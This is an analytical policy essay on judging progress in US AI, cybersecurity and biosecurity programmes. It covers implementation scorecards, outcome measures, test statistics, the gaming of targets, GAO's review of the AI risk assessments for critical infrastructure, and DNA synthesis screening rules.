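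CSET's description of the tracker doesn't mention a column for completion, and the researchers last updated the data on 6 November 2025. A journalist or congressional aide can use the tracker to decide whom to ask and the Wilson Center's review to decide what to ask about. Ideally, an implementation tracker would combine the two, with a row for each task and a link to the evidence.

### How a score can fall

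The Wilson Center's review shows the status on a single date. In cybersecurity, reviewers have scored the same 82 recommendations every year since 2021.

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to devise a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and a successor project now reports on them each year. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that the number of fully implemented recommendations had fallen for the first time.

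| Year | Fully implemented | Nearing implementation | Share in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 (22%) | 11 | 35% |
| 2022 | 25 (30%) | 23 | 59% |
| 2023 | 33 (40%) | 23 | 68% |
| 2024 | 39 (48%) | 26 | 79% |
| 2025 | 29 (35%) | 28 | 70% |

The net loss of ten was about a quarter of the 39 recommendations that had been complete a year earlier. Ma linked the reversal to programme cuts and a lack of stable leadership at important agencies. One recommendation that lost its full rating was for a cyber bureau at the State Department. The department had set up the bureau in 2022, and Congress had then written it into law. But its ambassador left in January 2025, Trump had not nominated a successor, and staff and budget cuts threatened its work.

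Legal authority can disappear too. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025, and a spokesperson for the federal cyber defence agency called the lapse "a serious blow". The agency had also lost nearly a third of its workforce, including people who exchanged information with companies. A reviewer who had marked these arrangements as complete years earlier and not checked again would have missed these changes.

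The scores also have problems. The project counts a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken "other definitive action". The State Department bureau still met that definition because the law was still in force. Ma was right to lower the rating, since a bureau without staff or money can do little, but she used a stricter test than the published one.

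It isn't clear how far that stricter test should go. Ma wrote that a defence law had "fully implemented" the recommendation for a joint cyber planning group, then described staff cuts that had stalled the group's plans to add hundreds of partners. If staff losses count against another recommendation, they should count against this one too.

The project also promotes the recommendations that it scores, and the administration never promised to carry out all of them. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025) noted that the administration regarded some of the work it had ended as censorship. A lower score can therefore result from a deliberate change of policy as well as from neglect, and readers who agree with the change may welcome the lower score.

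The project's summaries also need checking. The headline figure in *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) was "about 80 percent", which matches the combined share of recommendations that were implemented or nearly implemented. The 2025 report covers 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, and its text states that more than three quarters fall into those two groups. But its chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, which is 68%.

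Some of the Action Plan's outputs could be lost in the same way. The Commerce Department's testing body, for example, has published several evaluations of Chinese AI models but can't continue without staff and money. The Wilson Center reviewers suggested that Congress require a regular public report on the 103 recommendations. Whoever writes it would need to keep the same list and definitions from year to year, and be willing to lower a rating.

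### Why count outputs at all?

Counting outputs is reasonable in a plan's first year, because there is often nothing else to count. Agencies have to choose a site, negotiate a lease and issue permits before anyone can build a data centre. The Energy Department has announced about $1.9 billion in funding for power line upgrades and similar work, but it is unrealistic to expect much new capacity within months.

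Outputs are easy to check, but it would be hard to show that the plan caused an early change in the economy. Counting outputs is especially useful for finding neglected work. If an agency was supposed to publish guidance and nobody can find any after a year, that is worth asking about, though the agency may have an explanation.

The administration gave more than one timetable for the plan, which affects how patient a reviewer should be. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan, described it in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* as a set of steps for the next one to three years, using money and legal powers that agencies already had. Seven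 completed outputs after thirteen months is a poor result by Kratsios's timetable, but agencies could have almost two more years under Ball's.

The defence weakens as that time passes. For the next review, the Wilson Center reviewers want evidence that grants have reached workers, that federal sites have working infrastructure and that export applications have become financed agreements. Ball's longest timetable ends in July 2028, so an agency that can show only a request for information by then will have missed every schedule the administration gave.

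## Which measures would show that risk has fallen?

The best evidence would be a fall in harm, or in how often realistic attacks succeed, measured the same way before and after an agency acted. A list of finished tasks can't show either. Better measures exist for some security risks, but they cost more to produce, officials can manipulate them too, and they can mislead when attackers change tactics.

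### What makes a good measure

GAO published a list of nine attributes of a successful performance measure, and some of its later lists add a baseline as a tenth. Six of these attributes matter most when judging a progress report.

A measure needs a link to the agency's goal, or staff will have reasons to work on something else. It also needs a clear definition that matches the way staff calculate it, a numerical target to show whether the agency is doing as well as expected, and a baseline to compare later figures with. It should be objective (reasonably free from bias and manipulation) and reliable (giving the same result under the same conditions).

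One weak official measure comes from the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, Biden's plan for protecting government and private computer systems. The White House listed 69 initiatives for carrying out the strategy, and staff at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates this work, said the percentage completed on time would serve as "an overall performance measure".

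A stronger version might be: "In unannounced tests of 200 randomly chosen internet-facing federal systems each year, the share that an outside team could break into within five working days fell from 40% in 2023 to 20% in 2026." These numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Initiatives completed on time | Systems that testers can break into |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the goal | Weak, because an agency can finish a task without improving security | Strong, because the goal is systems that are harder to attack |
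| Clear definition | Only if the office says what counts as complete | Yes, including who tests and for how long |
| Numerical target | Presumably 100% | 20% by 2026 |
| Objectivity | Low, because the office helps to set the tasks and deadlines | Higher, because outsiders choose the systems and test them |
| Reliability | Depends on how strictly officials judge unfinished work | Good, if testers have similar skills and rules each year |
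| Baseline | None | 40% in 2023 |

The office's staff said that agencies had completed 10 of the strategy's 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023, or 91%. This official measure of progress does not show whether hackers were breaking into more or fewer federal systems than before.

The stronger measure would be expensive. If each test took three people a full week, the government would need about 13 full-time testers to run 200 tests a year. That many tests would be enough to detect the planned fall of 20 percentage points, because chance alone could shift the difference between the two years by about nine points either way.

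The British government had aimed to make every government organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. It acknowledges at the start of its new cyber plan that it will miss this target, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*. A vaguer target, such as to "strengthen resilience", would have made it easier for ministers to avoid that admission.

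### The dispute over the 2023 cybersecurity strategy

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (February 2024) compared the American strategy and its implementation plan with six characteristics that a national strategy should have. The two documents fully met four and fell short on the other two, costs and performance measures. Each initiative had a deliverable and a completion date, but the White House had set no measure of whether the work was improving information sharing or modernising agencies' defences.

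The cyber director's office replied that developing outcome measures wasn't yet feasible. Its staff saw the value of such measures but said they "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". In its written comments, the office called the matter an open research problem. It still agreed to look for initiatives that could have outcome measures.

GAO gave three examples to show that such measures were feasible, and the office replied that all three were measures of outputs. The office was right about most, but not all, of what GAO suggested.

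The first example concerned a rule requiring companies to report cyber incidents. GAO suggested counting the alerts that officials produced from these reports, then surveying the recipients about how the alerts had affected their security. The number of alerts is an output. The survey comes closer to measuring an outcome, although companies may not know whether an alert prevented an attack.

GAO also suggested counting the government's campaigns to disrupt hackers and measuring how quickly a joint task force could coordinate them. These figures would show whether the task force had become more active and faster, but not whether the hackers had stopped or continued from new servers.

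The third example was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Treasury already collected figures on the number and dollar value of ransomware incidents, and the reported total for 2021 was about $886 million. These figures measure harm, so it is hard to see why the office called them an output. The office could have published the 2021 figure as a baseline and reported the change each year.

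But the ransomware total would be difficult to interpret because it can include only the incidents that the Treasury hears about. If the strategy's new reporting rule worked, officials might learn of more incidents, and the total could rise. The total could also fall for reasons unrelated to the government, such as a large criminal gang breaking up.

The office therefore had good reason to say it couldn't yet prove what the strategy had achieved, but much less reason not to track harm at all. It was also inconsistent in rejecting GAO's examples because they were outputs while using on-time completion, which reveals even less about security, as the overall measure.

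Agencies may also fail to collect evidence if nobody requires it. A GAO review of efforts to strengthen the government's cyber workforce, reported by ExecutiveGov, found that 22 agencies had such initiatives but only nine had evaluated any aspect of their costs, benefits or performance. Most of the agencies said they couldn't see the data they would need. The government's 2023 cyber workforce strategy hadn't required them to evaluate anything. A guide from Harvard Kennedy School warns managers that they will hear many logical reasons why outcome measures are unobtainable, and advises them to listen carefully but insist on getting the measures.

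In July 2024 the office said it would apply validated measures where they existed. In February 2025 its officials described their approach to GAO, and by August 2025 they expected to satisfy the recommendation with a 2026 update to the plan. GAO still listed the recommendation as open then, a year and a half after making it, though officials under both presidents had accepted it.

Trump released a cyber strategy in March 2026, in which the White House (2026) said that six policy pillars would "guide implementation and measures for success". But the five-page document names no initiatives and gives no agency a specific role, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* The 2018 and 2023 strategies were each followed by a plan that set milestones and named the agencies responsible.

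The cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had said that an action plan would accompany the new strategy. Five days after the strategy's release, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the plan did not appear to have been released with it. SecurityWeek reported that performance metrics for agencies were expected in the following months. Cairncross left in November, and the Pentagon's chief information officer took over as acting director (Matishak, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, 2026).

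The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies and infrastructure, may offer the next chance to see better measures. Its October 2026 strategy set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Why security outcomes are hard to measure

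The worst events are so rare that a few years without one is weak evidence that risk has fallen. In May 2021, ransomware led the Colonial Pipeline Company to halt its pipeline, which caused petrol shortages across the southeastern United States. Suppose that attackers cause a disaster once every ten years on average. A four-year presidential term would then pass without one about 67% of the time. If a new mandate halved the risk, that figure would rise only to about 82%. A term without a disaster is therefore likely whether or not the mandate worked, and a president could take credit for it either way.

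Attacks can also stay hidden. In June 2022 a criminal began exploiting a flaw in a student loan website that a company ran for the Department of Education. Nobody detected the intruder until July. An honest report on security incidents through the end of June, written on time, would have left this one out.

Better detection can make security look worse by raising the number of reported incidents. Federal agencies reported 32,211 information security incidents in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's web page *Cybersecurity*. If the number rose the next year, attackers might have become more successful, or agencies might have become better at detecting incidents. The total also mixes different kinds of events. One common type in 2022 was "improper usage", which can mean that an employee broke the rules, with no hacker involved. The largest category that year was "Other/Unknown", for incidents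 that fitted no other category or had no identified cause.

Even an accurate count wouldn't show what caused a change. A president usually gives an order to all agencies at once, so there are no similar agencies without the order to compare them with. Comparing the same agencies before and after the order is a poor substitute, because the attackers, the software and the budgets have also changed.

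Officials could often create a comparison group by introducing a protection in stages and choosing at random which agencies get it first. Some agencies would be less protected for several months, but few protections can reach every agency on the same day anyway. In many cases, the only real change would be that the order would be random.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Testers don't have to wait for a real attack to gather evidence about risk, but a perfect score can be less reassuring than it sounds. If testers try 60 times to get an AI model to help with a dangerous task and it refuses every time, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%.

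Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in *n* independent tests, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To see why, let *p* be the chance that the model fails any one test. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

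When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*. For 60 tests, this approximation gives 5%, and the exact answer is 4.9%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a run with this few failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the model is safe.

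The rule assumes that the tests are independent, so 60 prompts that reword the same ten tricks may provide little more evidence than ten tests. Ten clean tests leave a possible failure rate of about 26%. The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so results from before a model update may not apply after it. Testers must recognise every failure and report every test. If a company repairs each failure and repeats the same 60 prompts until it gets a clean run, the rule doesn't apply.

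The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble what attackers will try. Attackers keep searching for weak points, including ones that testers may not know exist. Test orders sent to companies that make DNA may likewise differ from the orders an attacker would place.

Even a low failure rate may not be enough to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A progress report should therefore give the number of tests and failures as well as the pass rate, and explain how testers chose the tests.

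### When the threat grows faster than the defence

A defence can improve while the harm increases. A simple formula shows how:

harm = attempts × chance of success × damage

Here, "damage" means the average loss per successful attack. Suppose a mandate requires hospitals to halve the chance that an attempted break-in succeeds. They do, but over the same period new AI tools make attacks cheaper, and attempts quadruple. These figures are invented.

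| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $20 million |

The hospitals did everything the mandate required, but expected harm doubled. An official could truthfully report that the hospitals had met the target, even though patients were worse off than before. Still, it would be wrong to call the mandate a failure, because the harm would have reached $40 million without the new defence.

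Attempted attacks are likely to rise. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. In another case, reported in June, attackers used AI agents to test malicious code against different security products, which could also make attacks more likely to succeed. Defenders use AI too, for example to find flaws in source code, so it isn't clear whether overall harm will rise or fall.

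A report would be most useful if it estimated each part of the formula separately. Agencies have some control over the chance that an attempt succeeds and, by keeping good backups, over the damage it does. They have less control over the number of attempts, so it would be unfair to blame an agency for a worldwide increase in hacking or to praise it because a hacking gang stopped operating.

Testers face a related problem, because an old test gets easier to pass as defenders learn from it. If testers replace it with a harder one every year, nobody can compare results across years. They could run both each year, using the old attacks to see whether defences had improved and the latest attacks to see whether they had kept up.

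The formula is crude, partly because its three parts can affect one another. For example, attackers may respond to a better defence by choosing more valuable targets. The formula also produces an average, which works badly for catastrophes. If one attack in 10,000 could start an epidemic, nearly all the expected harm might come from an event that has never happened, and any estimate of the damage would be largely a guess.

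### How people game targets

Any measure becomes less trustworthy once people's jobs depend on it. In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor, a principle now known as Campbell's law.

Goodhart's law is similar. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. This can happen without dishonesty. Agencies with good security may hold more training sessions, for example, but ordering every agency to hold more sessions won't necessarily make them secure.

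In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied targets in England's National Health Service. The government gave hospital and ambulance organisations zero to three stars, largely according to whether they met their targets, and managers of organisations with bad ratings could lose their jobs.

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of letting them in.

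Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In some records, a suspicious number of ambulances had arrived just before the eight-minute limit.

In the most serious case, an eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, an estimated 25 or more patients lost vision over two years.

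Bevan and Hood couldn't determine how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. The targets did some harm, but they probably also got many patients treated sooner.

Security agencies could use the same tricks. An agency given 15 days to repair each software flaw could delay logging a flaw until the repair was nearly ready, much as hospitals left patients in ambulances. It could also move staff from unmeasured work, such as planning for a new kind of attack, to work that the target covers.

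One way to discourage misleading reports is to use several measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time. For example, an agency that reports faster repairs could also report how many of those repairs fail and how many flaws outsiders found before the agency logged them. But if there are too many measures, officials can publicise only the best result.

Unannounced tests are another remedy, because an agency can't bring in extra staff for a day it doesn't know about. A few senior people still have to know, so that nobody shuts down a hospital network in response to a fake attack. Reviewers can also use data that the agency doesn't collect itself and so can't edit to improve its score, such as insurers' claims or outside scans of its public websites. These sources are incomplete, since scans don't cover internal systems and many victims have no insurance.

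### Measures that agencies can use now

Intermediate measures fall between outputs and final outcomes. They show whether a defence works or how much it covers, so agencies do not have to wait years for a disaster to find out. Agencies can report several of these measures now if they define them carefully.

A test pass rate is the share of realistic attacks that a system resists. It is probably the most direct of these measures, because it estimates the chance of success in the harm formula. Its main weakness is that an agency may test only its strongest systems, so the testers should choose which systems to test at random.

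Time to repair is the number of days between someone finding a flaw and the agency fixing it. It matters because attackers can use a known flaw until it is fixed. An average can mislead if it leaves out flaws that are still open. If an agency fixes nine flaws in five days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, its average over completed repairs is five days, and the flaw that attackers have had the longest to use isn't counted. A better measure is the share of all known flaws fixed within a set period, reported with the age of the oldest one still open.

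Coverage is the share of systems or people that a protection reaches. The February 2026 attack that GAO described worked on devices that had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, so the share of devices that require one is a useful measure. The total number of devices also needs checking. If an agency protects 95% of the devices on its list, but the list leaves out a fifth of its devices, the real coverage is 76%. Attackers will look for the unprotected devices, so protecting the last few per cent can matter more than protecting the first 50%.

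Exercises in which officials rehearse their response to a simulated attack, such as the loss of a hospital's records, test people as well as machines. The number of exercises held is very weak evidence of readiness. The useful measures are how long staff took to notice the attack and to restore services, and how many problems from the previous exercise happened again. Someone outside the agency should write the scenario, because an easy one will produce good results.

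Agencies also need to check that an intermediate measure is related to harm, which they can do by comparing organisations that face similar threats. If the organisations that repair flaws fastest suffer just as many break-ins as the rest, they may be repairing the wrong flaws.

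## Did the AI risk assessments of critical infrastructure assess the risk?

An agency has to know which risks are largest before it can repair the right flaws. Biden's 2023 order required agencies to assess the risks of AI in power, water, finance and the rest of the country's critical infrastructure. By January 2024 they had delivered an assessment for every sector. But GAO examined all the assessments and found that none rated a risk by both its likelihood and the harm it could do.

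### What the order asked for

The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, from dams to financial services. Each has at least one lead agency, such as the Treasury for finance or the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA, part of DHS, leads eight sectors by itself.

*Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) gave the lead agencies 90 days to send DHS "an assessment of potential risks related to the use of AI" in their sectors, and required them to repeat the assessment at least once a year. They had to include ways AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and to "consider ways to mitigate these vulnerabilities". The order didn't require them to estimate how likely each risk was or to rank the risks, so an agency could comply by sending DHS a list.

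In its 29 January 2024 announcement on the order's first 90 days, the White House said that agencies had "completed risk assessments covering AI's use in every critical infrastructure sector". It said these assessments would ensure the country was "ahead of the curve" in using AI safely in essential services such as the electric grid.

### What GAO found

GAO's December 2024 audit, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, examined 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election systems. GAO drew up a list of six activities from federal guidance, including a 2012 guide to risk assessment by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and checked the list with experts, some of them at DHS. An assessment "fully addressed" an activity if it covered every element, and "partially addressed" it if it covered at least one but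 not all.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Rate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

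The assessments earned 48 out of a possible 51 full marks for method, uses and safeguards, but none out of 51 for identifying risks, rating them and matching safeguards to them. An overall score of 47% would hide this difference.

According to DHS, the agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, such as forecasting and detecting unusual events. They also proposed sensible safeguards, including backup systems and a "kill-switch" for an AI system that an attacker has taken over. But some of the work lacked detail. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming any of them.

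GAO didn't say which sector had which fault, because the assessments might contain sensitive information, but one can be identified from its published counts. The assessment of government facilities entirely missed four activities, the only four that any assessment entirely missed. This assessment, which the White House had counted as a completed risk assessment, must therefore be the one that identified no risks and no ways to reduce them.

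### Why a list of threats can't set priorities

GAO defined the level of risk as a combined measure of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. An example with invented figures shows why both are necessary. Suppose officials can deal with only one of three threats to a water system.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Damage if it happens | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
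| Criminals use AI-written emails to get into the billing system | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| A badly designed AI system runs pumps until they break | 10% | $40 million | $4 million |
| Attackers manipulate an AI system that controls water treatment | 0.5% | $300 million | $1.5 million |

If the officials have only the list of threats, they have no reason to choose any one of the three over the others. They will probably choose the emails if they also know how likely each threat is but not the damage it would do, and the attack on water treatment if they know the damage but not the likelihood. They can see that the pumps are the largest risk only if they multiply likelihood by damage.

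Most of the real assessments described impact, but only one gave likelihoods. Anyone using the others to set priorities would tend to put the most dramatic threat first, even if it was not the largest risk.

The estimated chances can be rough. If experts can only put the chance of the attack on water treatment between 0.1% and 1%, its expected damage is between $300,000 and $3 million a year, and the pumps still rank first. If the chance might be above about 1.3%, the ranking could change, and the officials would know to investigate that estimate.

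GAO gave no partial credit for rating the level of risk, even to assessments that described impact. That seems fair, because impact alone isn't enough to determine the level of risk.

### Delivery and quality

The White House said that agencies had completed the assessments, and GAO found that none fully assessed the risk. Both statements were true. The White House meant that the agencies had submitted the documents the order required, and GAO's auditors agreed that they had. GAO's finding was about whether those documents were good enough to use.

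The White House's wording was quite accurate. It said the assessments covered "AI's use" in every sector, and identifying uses of AI was the only activity that all 17 assessments fully addressed.

The White House's claim that the assessments put the country ahead is much harder to defend. It is a claim about their quality, and even their outcomes, but the only evidence the White House gave was that agencies had delivered them. It published the fact sheet on the day that GAO gives as the deadline, so DHS probably hadn't had time to study what the agencies sent. Assessments that list risks without showing which are largest also can't ensure that anyone uses AI safely on the electric grid.

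An official could reasonably object that GAO judged the agencies by a test that wasn't in the order, since they did what Biden had told them to do. This is a weaker defence of the order itself. The government's own guide to assessing risk was 11 years old when Biden signed, and his staff could have added a sentence requiring agencies to rate each risk. Delivering an assessment would then have been better evidence of its quality, because an agency that sent only a list would not have completed the task.

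The White House could also have reported that nine agencies had delivered all the assessments and that DHS had not yet reviewed them. That would have been less impressive, but it would not have left a false impression for an audit to correct.

### Why the agencies fell short

The lead agencies told GAO that finishing the assessments in 90 days was a significant challenge. They had even less time to work with CISA's template, which set out the sections for an assessment. CISA held a workshop a week after Biden signed the order, but agencies didn't receive the template until November or December 2023 (GAO gives both dates), and the assessments were due by the end of January 2024.

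The agencies also had little historical data from which to calculate, for example, how often AI fails at water plants. CISA officials said that such data was limited and that AI and its uses in infrastructure were constantly changing.

This is a good reason not to give precise percentages, but a weaker reason to leave out likelihood altogether. An agency could have rated each threat as low, medium or high and explained how unsure it was. One assessment included likelihood despite the same short deadline, but it too failed to combine likelihood with impact.

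The template probably explains the gaps in the assessments better than either the deadline or the data does. It had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the safeguards. But according to GAO, the 2023 template and guidance left out likelihood, the level of risk, and the links between safeguards and risks. These omissions match the three activities for which no assessment earned full marks. Most agencies seem to have filled in the template competently without going beyond it.

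DHS therefore bears much of the responsibility. It issued the template, received the completed assessments, and, through CISA, was responsible for nine of the 17. No agency outside DHS was responsible for catching the template's omissions before agencies used it.

### How DHS responded

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fix its guidance and template and share them with all the lead agencies. DHS agreed and had already begun. Its revised template of August 2024 covered specific threats and their consequences, linked safeguards to particular uses of AI, and included percentages or rankings. It filled most of the gaps but still didn't fully address likelihood or the level of risk. In November 2024 DHS issued a broader framework for AI in infrastructure, which CISA officials said covered impact but not likelihood.

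In a letter to GAO on 2 December 2024, DHS promised further guidance with "consequence and likelihood scoring". It expected to finish the guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. DHS said it would keep discussing the scoring with agencies before they submitted that round, so some agencies might have used it before the guidance was finished.

Trump revoked the order about a week before the second round was due. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS expected to finish on 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised.

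DHS blamed a policy review for the delay. In March 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14239, giving the national security adviser 180 days to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend changes. DHS told GAO that the order had paused work under Biden's 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security, and that no sector assessments could go ahead until the review was complete. The 180 days ended in September 2025, about ten months before GAO's update.

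The review explains the lack of new assessments well, but it only partly explains the unfinished guidance. GAO had asked DHS to correct a template, which DHS could have done while it waited. But staff might reasonably hesitate to write instructions for an exercise that the White House could cancel or redesign.

It isn't unusual for a recommendation to still be open after 19 months. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), DHS had 507 open recommendations in July 2026. It had carried out 86% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. In its letter to the homeland security secretary, GAO drew attention to several cybersecurity problems, but not to AI risk assessments.

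The revocation also left in place a 2021 defence law that, as GAO notes, requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors. But GAO's summary of that duty doesn't mention AI, so an agency might meet it without considering AI.

### What has replaced the assessments

Nothing comparable appears to have replaced the assessments. The government hasn't published any later AI assessment of a sector, though the 17 original assessments aren't public either. It isn't clear how much of the second round the agencies had drafted when Trump revoked the order.

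For more than a year, the agencies also lacked their usual way of consulting industry. Of the 18 industry councils that GAO surveyed, 17 said their lead agency had asked for their views on AI risks for the first round of assessments. These councils worked with the government through an advisory body that DHS cancelled in March 2025, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. DHS announced a replacement on 1 July 2026, as reported in FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). The new body could help agencies prepare better assessments, but setting it up does not by itself improve them.

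CISA's October 2026 strategy gives little sign that a new round of assessments is a priority. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the strategy mentions AI only briefly. DiMolfetta reported that the agency is still rebuilding after staff cuts. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security also sets duties for infrastructure, mainly on cyber defence.

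The National Risk Register, a planned list of the main risks to the country, may be the closest thing to a successor. According to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, Trump's March 2025 order gave officials 240 days to create it, which put the deadline in November 2025. Seven months after the deadline, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still described the register as something to be implemented.

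The strategy calls for an approach that "quantifies risk", which GAO found the 2024 assessments did not do. But it mentions AI only as a technology to build and use, and says officials should rely on "realistic assessments" rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This guidance could sensibly stop unlikely disasters from taking up all the money, but it could also keep AI off the register, because a new risk with little historical data will always look somewhat speculative.

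## How can claims of progress on biological risk be checked?

An outsider can check whether the government has published rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and can find some companies that say they follow them. There is much less public evidence on whether companies do follow them, and almost none on how often screening stops someone who wants to make a weapon. The White House replaced the rules in November 2026, 15 months after Trump's deadline, and the new rules could produce better evidence from late 2027.

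### The risk and the main control

The worry is that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or make an existing one worse. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), says that people outside state weapons programmes increasingly have access to capabilities that only those programmes once had. It attributes this to AI that supplies biological knowledge or helps with design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation.

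A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical genetic material. Laboratories commonly order this material from companies called providers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step as the key point for intercepting misuse. A provider can also check an order without knowing whether the customer had help from AI.

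When providers screen an order, they look for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check the buyer's identity and the order's scientific purpose, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. They may still fill a flagged order, because vaccine researchers, for example, may need material from dangerous viruses.

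Some of this screening is much older than any mandate. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to companies that began checking orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. The government first issued guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major providers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A future count of companies that screen should leave out those that did so before the mandate.

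### What was due, and what appeared

| Source | What was due | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | A screening framework within 180 days | The framework, on 29 April 2024 |
| The 2024 framework | Rules for federally funded buyers from 26 April 2025, with stricter ones from 13 October 2026 | An order to revise or replace the framework, nine days after the first date |
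| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | A revised or new framework within 90 days | A new policy, on 5 November 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Enforcement, and a way for providers to share data on suspicious customers, with no deadline | Enforcement rules in the November 2026 policy, but no known sharing mechanism |

The White House science office (OSTP) essentially met Biden's 180-day deadline, which fell on a Saturday, by publishing its framework the following Monday. In its announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the office encouraged providers to screen. The pressure to do so came from a condition on their customers' funding, which the health department set out on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

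Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, on 5 May 2025. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That period ended on 3 August 2025 with no new framework. In September 2026, the ASPR page still carried a notice that agencies "will revise or replace" the old one.

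In the meantime, it was hard to tell which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Trump's order had countermanded the funding requirements. In August the Wilson Center reviewers wrote that the 2024 framework "already applies" to federal funding. A university purchasing officer could reasonably have believed either. An official could truthfully have said throughout this period that the United States had a screening framework, but the purchasing officer still would not have known whether to follow it.

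By 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center reviewers had found neither a sharing mechanism nor a replacement policy with the enforcement the Action Plan called for. The White House published its new policy exactly ten weeks later, so anyone who quotes the review now needs to add that the second half of this finding is out of date.

The new policy is considerably stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, summarised it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* If an order is at least 50 nucleotides long (nucleotides are the units that make up DNA and RNA), the supplier has to have it checked by a screener that NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has verified. Suppliers also have to check who is buying, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break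 the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use.

This answers the Action Plan's call for enforcement, at least on paper, but the other half of the recommendation still looks unfinished. Screeners will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, but that is different from one provider warning another about a customer it has just turned away.

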